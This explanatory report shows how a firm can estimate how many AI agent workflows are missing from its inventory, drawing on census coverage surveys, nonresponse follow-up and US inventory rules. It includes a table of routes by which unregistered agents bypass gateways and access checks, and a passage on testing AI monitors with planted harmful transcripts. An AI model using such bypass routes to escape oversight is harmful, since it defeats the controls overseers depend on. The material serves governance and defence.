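Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thorough the detection methods were. If the firm's searchers would notice an unlisted workflow in only half of the teams that have one, 50 searches that find nothing count as only 25, and the limit doubles to 12%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can also overstate the true frequency. The firm should therefore report the 6% as an upper limit, not as an estimate.

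### The check on the 2020 census

The US Census Bureau has used a follow-up survey to measure errors in its census since 1950. *The Post-Enumeration Survey* (2021), published by the bureau, describes the 2020 version, in which staff listed homes and people from scratch in about 10,000 blocks and matched them to the census. *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a review by the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, explains that the surveyors made their own address list and kept their work separate from the census. Because the survey also misses people, the bureau applies the two-list formula to the results.

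The survey found almost no error in the national total. According to *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022), the count was too low by 0.24%, or about 782,000 people, with a standard error of 0.25%. A separate estimate, based mainly on records of births, deaths, migration and Medicare enrolment, put the shortfall at 0.35%, within a range from a 0.22% overcount to a 1.21% undercount. Nobody knows the true population, but the two methods used largely different sources and gave similar estimates.

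The errors for particular groups were much larger:

| Group | Net error in the 2020 census |
|---|---|
| American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations | −5.64% |
| Hispanic people | −4.99% |
| Black people | −3.30% |
| Non-Hispanic White people | +1.64% |
| Asian people | +2.62% |

The Congressional Research Service's *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census* (2025) reports that six states had significant undercounts and eight had overcounts, ranging from −5.04% in Arkansas to +6.79% in Hawaii. Coverage was also uneven in Uruguay's 2023 census, where omissions were more common in areas of lower socioeconomic status, according to *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (2026).

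The national error was small despite 18.8 million omissions, about 5.8% of the people living in households. Duplicates and other wrongly counted people offset some of these omissions, and others were included in the total as records that lacked personal details. Errors in an inventory could cancel out in the same way. If the firm had 400 rows and an estimated 400 workflows, it might conclude that nothing was missing, even if 100 rows were duplicates or retired entries and 100 workflows had no row. The firm should therefore estimate completeness by matching individual workflows to rows, rather than by comparing the totals.

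### Cost and small groups

A thorough search is expensive, which is the reason to search only a sample of teams. The Census Bureau's *2020 Post Enumeration Survey Overview* notes that the first such survey, in 1950, cost 20 times as much per unit as the census. Sampling also limits what the results can show. In *Recommendations Regarding the Use of the 2020 Post-Enumeration Survey Coverage Results* (2023), the bureau decided against using the 2020 survey to correct its population estimates because the sample was too small for reliable county figures. Accurate figures for every city would have effectively required a second census.

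The bureau could have filled the gaps by assuming that each group had the same error in every county as it had nationally, but this could have produced misleading local estimates. In 1990, 2000 and 2010, estimates based on that kind of assumption suggested an undercount in Washington, D.C., because the city has many Black residents and renters, who were undercounted nationally. The 2020 model allowed for differences between states and suggested an overcount there, though it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

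If the example firm has ten departments, a sample of 50 teams includes about five from each, which is too few to publish a completeness figure for each department. The firm also should not assume that a subsidiary registers its scripts as often as head office does. A board that needs a separate figure for one department has to pay for more searches there.

### Staff who hide their tools

Drawing teams at random prevents bias in where the searchers look, but they can still miss workflows in the teams they visit. *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods* (2026) notes that a census and its follow-up survey are often only approximately independent. The Congressional Research Service lists people who want to remain hidden among those who are hard to count, and such people have as much reason to avoid the second interviewer as the first. Young children may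 be another example. The 2020 follow-up survey put their undercount at 2.79%, while an estimate from birth and other records put it at 5.4%. One plausible reason for the gap is that some parents left a child out of both interviews.

Concealment distorts the result much as it does in an employee survey. If staff hide half of the 16 unlisted workflows in the 50 teams, completeness appears to be 75% instead of 60%, and coverage appears to be 56% (18/32) instead of 45%. That is still below the board's 70% target, but a firm closer to its target could wrongly conclude that it had reached it.

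The searchers can check what share of the listed workflows they miss by searching without the inventory and then comparing their results with it. If the inventory lists 24 workflows in the 50 teams and they find 20 of those, they missed a sixth of the listed workflows. They probably missed a larger share of the unlisted ones.

An amnesty would help here, as it would in an employee survey, and the firm could still require owners to register their tools or shut them down. Many workflows would then enter the inventory before the search begins. That is good for oversight, but it would inflate the completeness figure unless the firm had saved a copy of the inventory before announcing the amnesty. The amnesty should cover every team, because offering it only to the sampled teams would change their behaviour and make them unrepresentative.

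Privacy is a fair objection to this kind of search, because the records that reveal agents also reveal a lot about the people who run them. US law addresses a similar conflict in the American Community Survey, a large household survey, by requiring households to respond and the Census Bureau to keep their answers confidential. A firm could likewise require cooperation but bar searchers from reading message contents or giving managers names for discipline. The governance team would still need to know who owns each workflow. If the firm also excludes personal devices from the search, it should say so beside the estimate, which will omit any workflow that only those devices would reveal.

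### Workflows that belong to no team

Searching teams cannot find an agent that belongs to no team, such as one left running by a former employee or one operated by a contractor. The survey used to check the 2020 census had a similar gap because it left out student housing. It showed an undercount of 2.25% among men aged 18 to 29, while the main estimate from records showed a slight overcount. The National Academies think this exclusion likely explains the difference, because the census had serious problems counting students in college housing.

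To count these workflows, the firm could sample them as a separate group, drawing from its automated accounts without a current owner and its contracts with outside suppliers, after removing anything that the search of teams could have found. If this sample implied another 50 consequential workflows, all unlisted and ungoverned, the total would rise to 450 and coverage would fall to 180/450, or 40%. The estimate would still omit any agent that appears in no account, contract or team.

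### Changes during the search

Workflows start, stop and move between teams during the search. The census check asked people where they had lived on 1 April 2020, but the pandemic delayed the first interviews until late September, and a second round ran until March 2021. The National Academies judged that the delay probably made the answers less accurate.

The firm should also fix a date and count only the workflows in use then, including monthly jobs that did not run that day. It can check people's memories against logs and account records, which the census interviewers could not do. Finishing within a few weeks also helps because teams that hear about the search may switch off or rename their agents before they are searched.

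### Starting from what agents did

Tracing agents' actions back to workflows can supply a second list for an overlap estimate. If the actions are sampled at random, the tracing also closely resembles the auditor's test. For example, the firm might take a random sample of 100 payments that software released last month, trace each to its workflow, and check whether the inventory lists that workflow. This requires no cooperation from the agents' owners.

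However, this result is the share of payments that come from listed workflows, which can be much higher than the share of workflows listed. Suppose software released 1,000 payments, 900 from one listed workflow and ten from each of ten unlisted ones. About 90 of the 100 sampled payments would trace back to the inventory, although it lists only one of the 11 workflows. To estimate the number of workflows, the firm would have to weight each sampled payment by one over the number of payments its workflow released that month, just as it would correct for workflows with several users in an employee survey. The payments test works best as a supplement for types of action where a single unlisted agent could do serious damage.

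### Following up a sample of silent owners

Random selection can also help with the 30 listed workflows whose owners did not answer. In *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946), Hansen and Hurwitz proposed following up with only a random sample of the people who did not answer a mail survey, then using the sample's answers to represent all of them.

Suppose that the firm picks 12 of the 30 at random, inspects each workflow and finds that 4 are governed. The estimate for the whole list is

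(180 + 30 × 4/12) ÷ 240 = 190/240 = 79%

With a sample this size, from 5 to 17 of the 30 could be governed, so the 95% interval for the governed share is 77% to 82%. Without the follow-up, the firm would know only that the share was between 75% and 87.5%.

Herbert Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, tried this with nurses in California and Pennsylvania. About 53,000 had answered the original survey, at response rates of 27% and 39%. He sampled 1,300 of those who had not, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and got answers from 91%. In California, men were 6.0% of the first respondents but 10.6% of those in the follow-up, which raised the estimated share of men to 9.4%. The roughly 525 extra answers reduced the estimate's typical error from 3.4 percentage points to 1.0. The nurses' ratings of their hospitals hardly differed between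 the two groups, so the original survey had been accurate on that question, though only the follow-up could show this.

The method depends on getting answers from nearly everyone in the second sample. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) describes a follow-up to a US election survey that mailed questionnaires to 8,000 addresses and received 3,779 back. More than 85% of respondents said they had voted, but official turnout was 66.4% of eligible voters. The paper attributes the gap to non-response, though some respondents may also have falsely claimed to have voted.

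National surveys often have to accept a partial response. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Tom Smith, 2006) describes how that survey kept half of its 2,171 temporary non-respondents for further attempts and counted each one twice, for an overall response rate of 70.4%. A firm should do much better, because it can inspect a workflow even if the owner never replies.

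The PCAOB tells auditors to check whether their conclusion would change if every item they could not examine were wrong, and the firm can do the same if some of the 12 workflows remain unresolved. Suppose 4 of the 12 are governed, 6 are not and 2 are unresolved. Counting those 2 as ungoverned puts the list's coverage at 79%, and counting them as governed puts it at 81%, so the firm need not spend another week on them.

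## How to report coverage when the total is uncertain

A coverage report has to include both counts that anyone can check and an estimate that depends on an assumption. Without the estimate, readers will divide one count by another and call the result coverage. They also need the counts to see how much the firm has verified. The example firm could publish the statement below after comparing its inventory with the account scan, even before it searches a random sample of teams.

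### A model statement

| Item | Position on 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What the firm counts | Recurring work in which an AI model acts through tools, and whose failure could seriously harm people, money, data or critical systems |
| What "governed" means | A named owner, a completed risk assessment and working monitoring |
| Listed | 240 workflows: 180 governed, 30 not governed, 30 with no answer from the owner |
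| Known | 300 workflows: the 240 listed and 60 more that a scan of account permissions found, none of them governed |
| Estimated total | 350 to 600, assuming an odds ratio of 0.5 to 3 between the inventory and the scan, before chance error |
| Coverage | 30% to 60%, assuming that no unlisted workflow is governed |
| Not examined | Contractors' own computers and employees' personal devices |
| Last test of completeness | Account scan, November 2026; no random search yet |

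Without the two definitions, a reader might think that the 240 include every chatbot, or that "governed" only means approved. Readers can tell from the date that a workflow started in December is new and wasn't left off the list by mistake.

The 30 workflows with no answer need their own entry. If the firm left them out, readers would calculate coverage as 180/210, or 86%. If it counted them as ungoverned, readers would think it had found 60 listed workflows without governance, when it has found 30.

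The count of known workflows shows that part of the gap is confirmed, because the firm can name 60 of the workflows missing from the list. A reader who saw only "240 listed, 350 to 600 estimated" could dismiss everything above 240 as speculation.

The range for the total is calculated from the overlap between the two lists, under different assumptions about how strongly the lists depend on each other. It is therefore not a confidence interval, and its midpoint is not a best guess. Because the statement gives the odds ratio, a reader who thinks it could be 5 can calculate a total of 300 + 5 × 100 = 800 workflows and a coverage of 22.5%. Allowing for chance error would widen the range for the total to about 330 to 740 workflows, and the range for coverage to between 24% and 64%.

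Coverage could be as low as 180/600 (30%), if none of the silent owners' workflows are governed, or as high as 210/350 (60%), if all of them are. Most of this uncertainty comes from the total number of workflows. If the firm visited all 30 silent owners and found 10 governed workflows, the range would only narrow to 32–54%.

Without the last two items, readers would take 600 as a maximum for the whole firm. It is a maximum only for workflows that the inventory or the scan could have included, and a contractor's agent may be outside both.

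### Splitting the statement

An average can look respectable while the most dangerous workflows have little oversight. Suppose that the firm splits its figures at a worst plausible loss of $5m:

| | $5m or more | Under $5m | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Governed | 12 | 168 | 180 |
| Not governed | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| No answer | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Unlisted, found by the scan | 20 | 40 | 60 |
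| Estimated total | 77–160 | 273–440 | 350–600 |
| Coverage | 8–31% | 38–68% | 30–60% |

The firm can show that 75% of its listed workflows are governed, but only 30% of those that could lose $5m or more. The estimated total for that group is less certain, because only 15 of its workflows are on both lists. Even if the lists are independent, the group's total could be anywhere from about 75 to 140 through chance alone. The firm should still publish the split, because 12 governed out of 60 known workflows is alarming whatever the total.

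The split should follow possible harm and not how advanced the AI is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, makes this point in a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) notes that a simple rule-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. (The framework calls AI "super intelligence", following a recent executive order.)

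A split also gives managers a reason to move workflows into the lower group. US federal policy has a partial remedy. Vought lists categories of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who decides that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary of each such decision. The firm could similarly report how many workflows it had moved below $5m since its last statement, with a reason for each. The labels need checking in any case. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses.

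AI developers that publish a monitoring figure should split it by type of deployment. An invented developer might have these figures:

| Deployment | Sessions per month | Monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' coding tools | 1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| Research clusters | 20,000 | 60% |
| Tests by outside organisations | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| All | 1,025,000 | 98.6% |

The 98.6% is correct, but it would reassure a reader who most needed to know about the research clusters.

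Such a developer should also report how often its monitoring leads to action. Suppose it plants 100 transcripts of harmful behaviour. The monitor flags 90, later filters discard 30 of those, and human reviewers escalate 45 of the remaining 60. The developer could truthfully report a 90% detection rate, although reviewers escalated only 45% of the planted transcripts. Even 45% would be too optimistic if real harmful behaviour were harder to recognise than the planted examples. The delay before escalation matters too, since a reviewer who reads a transcript a week later can't prevent the damage.

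### When finding workflows makes the figure worse

If the firm registers the 60 workflows that the scan found, the governed share of its known workflows falls from 75% (180/240) to 60% (180/300), even though oversight has not worsened. A manager whose bonus depends on that share therefore has an incentive not to scan.

The most useful remedy is to restate earlier figures using the new list. Suppose the firm listed 220 workflows in June, 150 of them governed, and reported 68% coverage. Account records now show that 50 of the 60 newly found workflows were already running in June. The restated June figure is 150/270, or 56%, so coverage has risen by four points since June, not fallen by eight as the original figure implied. The restated figure is probably still too high, because the scan could not find unlisted workflows that had stopped before November.

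The firm should also explain why the number of known workflows changed:

| | Workflows |
|---|---|
| Listed in June | 220 |
| Already running in June, found since | +50 |
| Started since June | +38 |
| Retired | −8 |
| Added or removed by a change of definition | 0 |
| Known in November | 300 |

GAO found all of these causes in the IRS inventory. Most of the listed uses had begun within three years, but others were old uses that officials had only just identified. The IRS also removed some entries because it had abandoned the project or mislabelled it as AI. Federal definitions also changed, so agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. Without a table like the one above, readers could not separate growth in AI from changes in reporting.

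Government-wide figures have the same problem. ExecutiveGov treats the 2025 total of 3,611 uses at 56 agencies as evidence of how quickly the government is adopting AI. But FedScoop notes that the categories of use differed slightly from the previous year's, which makes it hard to tell which kinds of use grew.

The report should list newly found workflows on a separate line, along with how much searching it took to find them. A board learns more from "60 found by one scan of all accounts; 25 since governed or shut down" than from a lower coverage percentage. If the next scan finds 20, there may be fewer unlisted workflows, or the scan may have been less careful, so the firm should keep the method the same or report the change.

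Paying people for each workflow they find would encourage searching, but it would also encourage them to split one workflow into four, or to delay registering their own until a reward was available. An auditor should confirm that each find is a distinct workflow, and owners who register their own tools should get an amnesty rather than a payment. Managers could be responsible for a fixed group, such as the 300 workflows known on 30 November. If the number governed in that group rises from 180 to 240 by June, the manager has raised the share from 60% to 80%, and later discoveries can't reduce that share. The firm would still report coverage of all workflows to the board, because the fixed group leaves out anything found afterwards.

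A dashboard that uses colours should show green only if the firm has recently tested completeness and even the low end of its coverage range meets the target. If no one has tested completeness, the dashboard should show grey for "unknown", unless the known workflows already put the target out of reach, in which case it should show red. Managers may learn to ignore grey, especially if it has no consequences for them. The board could prevent this by setting a date after which grey becomes red.

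### How much of the estimate to publish

An auditor might want the firm to publish only the verified counts of 180 governed workflows and 300 known ones, because anyone with access can check those row by row, but nobody can check the estimated total. That total depends on an odds ratio the firm chose, and the firm could raise its reported coverage from 30% to 51% by choosing 0.5 instead of 3. The critics of the UK slavery estimate had a similar worry when they proposed counting only observed victims.

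One reason to publish an estimate is that readers will otherwise make their own, usually by assuming that nothing is missing. The firm also needs an estimate to plan its staffing. If governing a workflow takes three days of staff time, the verified counts imply a backlog of 90 to 120 workflows, or 270 to 360 days of work. The estimated total implies 140 to 420 workflows, or 420 to 1,260 days. A firm that budgeted from the verified counts could run out of staff time with most of the work undone.

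Under Manski's approach, the firm would publish only bounds that optimists and sceptics can both accept, so it could not choose an odds ratio. From the known workflows alone, coverage is above zero and, if every unlisted workflow is ungoverned, at most 70% (210/300). But the firm can't use these bounds to show that it has met a target. If it governed all 60 workflows from the scan, the upper bound would rise to 90%, but the lower bound would still be zero because the total could be any size.

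The model statement meets each side's needs as long as the counts come first and the assumptions are next to the estimates. A firm that cannot defend any limits on the odds ratio should omit the estimated total and publish the counts with the 70% upper bound. It should then pay for a random search, which gives a maximum that does not depend on how the lists overlap.

### Controlling access instead of counting

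Some security engineers would rather spend the money on controlling what agents can access than on counting workflows. They argue that if every agent has to pass through a gateway or use its own registered credentials to do anything important, an unlisted agent will fail. The firm then needs a complete list of its payment systems and customer databases, which is much easier to compile than a list of every script. The control also works on agents written later, whereas an estimate is out of date as soon as a new agent starts running.

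How well this works depends on where the control is. A gateway that handles requests to language models sees different things from a check at the system where the agent acts, such as the payment system:

| Route | Gateway for model requests | Check at the system where the agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Script that uses an employee's own model account | Misses it | Stops it if the system requires registered agent credentials |
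| Model that runs on a laptop | Misses it | Stops it if the system requires registered agent credentials |
| Agent that works in an employee's logged-in browser | Usually misses it | Sees an ordinary employee |
| Agent inside approved software | Usually misses it | Sees the software's existing account |
| Contractor's agent on the contractor's systems | Misses it | Sees only the finished work |
| Second workflow that borrows a registered agent's credentials | Sees the first agent | Sees the first agent |

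The check at the payment system is much stronger than the gateway, but four of the six routes still bypass it. A problem like the contractor's agent has already occurred at the IRS, where officials did not know that their identity-checking contractor was using AI. The Cloud Security Alliance also warns that unknown agents may inherit permissions through existing tools and service accounts. It argues that governing agents from a single control point will be difficult because employees create them in so many places.

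Access control is still the best protection for workflows that could lose $5m or more. Releasing a large payment could require either a registered agent or a person who confirms it on a separate device, which would also stop most agents that work through an employee's browser. This is too much trouble for every spreadsheet and mailbox, so the firm still needs to estimate what it has missed there. It also needs to check the payment control, for example by tracing a random sample of payments back to whoever or whatever started them.

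### What current rules ask for

US federal agencies have the clearest duty to keep an AI inventory. Congress has written that duty into law, according to FedScoop. Under Vought's policy, each agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies must update its inventory at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. The agency's chief AI officer must also keep a central record of high-impact uses.

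OMB's 2025 form has no field for how many AI uses an agency may have missed or how it looked for them. An agency that believes it has no AI must notify OMB and post a notice on its website, but the instructions do not require it to search first.

The form records when each use began operating, and each use has an identifier that the agency must not reuse. OMB could use this information to calculate how long uses usually take to reach the inventory, and from that estimate how many recent ones are still missing. This would be harder for outsiders because agencies may remove the identifiers from the public version.

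OMB's rules on secrecy are also worth copying. An agency may not withhold a use from the public list to avoid embarrassment. If it withholds a use for a valid reason but has waived a safety requirement for that use, it must still include the use in a published total of waivers. A firm could likewise hide the details of a confidential workflow but still count it. GAO similarly suggested that the IRS's criminal investigators could give the main inventory a brief description of each tool and keep the details in a separate inventory.

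Banks face weaker expectations. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, describes keeping comprehensive information on models in use or under development as "common industry practice". It sets no expectation that banks estimate how many models are missing from those records, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. The accompanying bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from the guidance, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The bulletin also announced plans to ask banks how they use agentic AI.

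The November framework for examiners does cover agents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that a "complete inventory" may support a bank's governance and that internal reports may include important uses, their owners, incidents and the results of assurance work. But the framework sets no requirements, so no bank has to show that its inventory is complete or estimate how much is missing from it.

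Regulators could improve on this with little effort by adding two questions to the federal form, asking how the agency last searched for unlisted uses and how many it found. Requiring a full estimate from every agency would be premature, because a small office with six uses has too little data for one. A large tax agency or bank has enough data, so regulators could reasonably require an estimate from it.

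### When the methods disagree

A firm that uses several methods will probably get several totals. Suppose that the example firm eventually has these four:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Employee survey, March | 720 agents |
| Inventory and scan, November | 300 workflows |
| Overlap of the two lists, November | 400 workflows if the lists are independent |
| Random search of teams, November | 520 workflows, give or take 130 |

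Averaging these figures would be a mistake. The first is in a different unit, and the second is only a minimum, so the total could be well above it. Even if the firm converted the survey result into workflows, averaging it with the minimum would bias the estimate downward.

The firm should first convert the survey's count of agents into a count of consequential workflows. Suppose follow-up interviews show that employees reported an average of 1.5 agents per workflow, and that three-quarters of the workflows are consequential. The 720 agents then represent 480 workflows, of which 360 are consequential. This total is lower than those from the overlap and the search, although the survey's had seemed the highest before the conversion.

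The next step is to account for the different dates of the search and the survey. The search found 52 consequential workflows in a tenth of the teams, and 7 of those began after March. Leaving out those 7 gives 45, which implies about 450 workflows across all teams in March, if few have stopped since. That reduces the difference between the search and survey estimates from 160 to 90.

Blind spots in the survey may explain the rest of the difference. The searchers can check how many of the 45 older workflows employees had reported in March. If they had reported 36, the survey captured 80% of them, and dividing its count of 360 by 0.80 gives 450, which agrees with the search. The firm would also learn that its employees leave out about a fifth of their workflows when asked. It could use that rate to correct the next survey, if it asks the same questions in the same way.

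The overlap estimate was lower than the search result for a different reason. A total of 520 would mean that 220 workflows were on neither list, compared with the 100 expected if the lists were independent. That implies an odds ratio of 2.2, so the scan was worse at finding unlisted workflows than listed ones. The odds ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 3.5 within the search's margin of error. That range is too wide to settle on a value, but it does make 0.5 look doubtful. The firm could now replace the estimated total in its statement with the search's range of 390 to 650, which gives coverage of 28% to 54%.

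If the estimates of the total still disagree, the firm should publish each one with its method. It should not report only the range where they overlap, because a narrow overlap can mean that one of the assumptions is wrong. Minimums are easier to combine. If an auditor can name 300 workflows and another reviewer can name 340, the total is at least 340, whatever the estimates are. When the board judges a claim that the firm has met its coverage target, it should use the highest total it cannot rule out.
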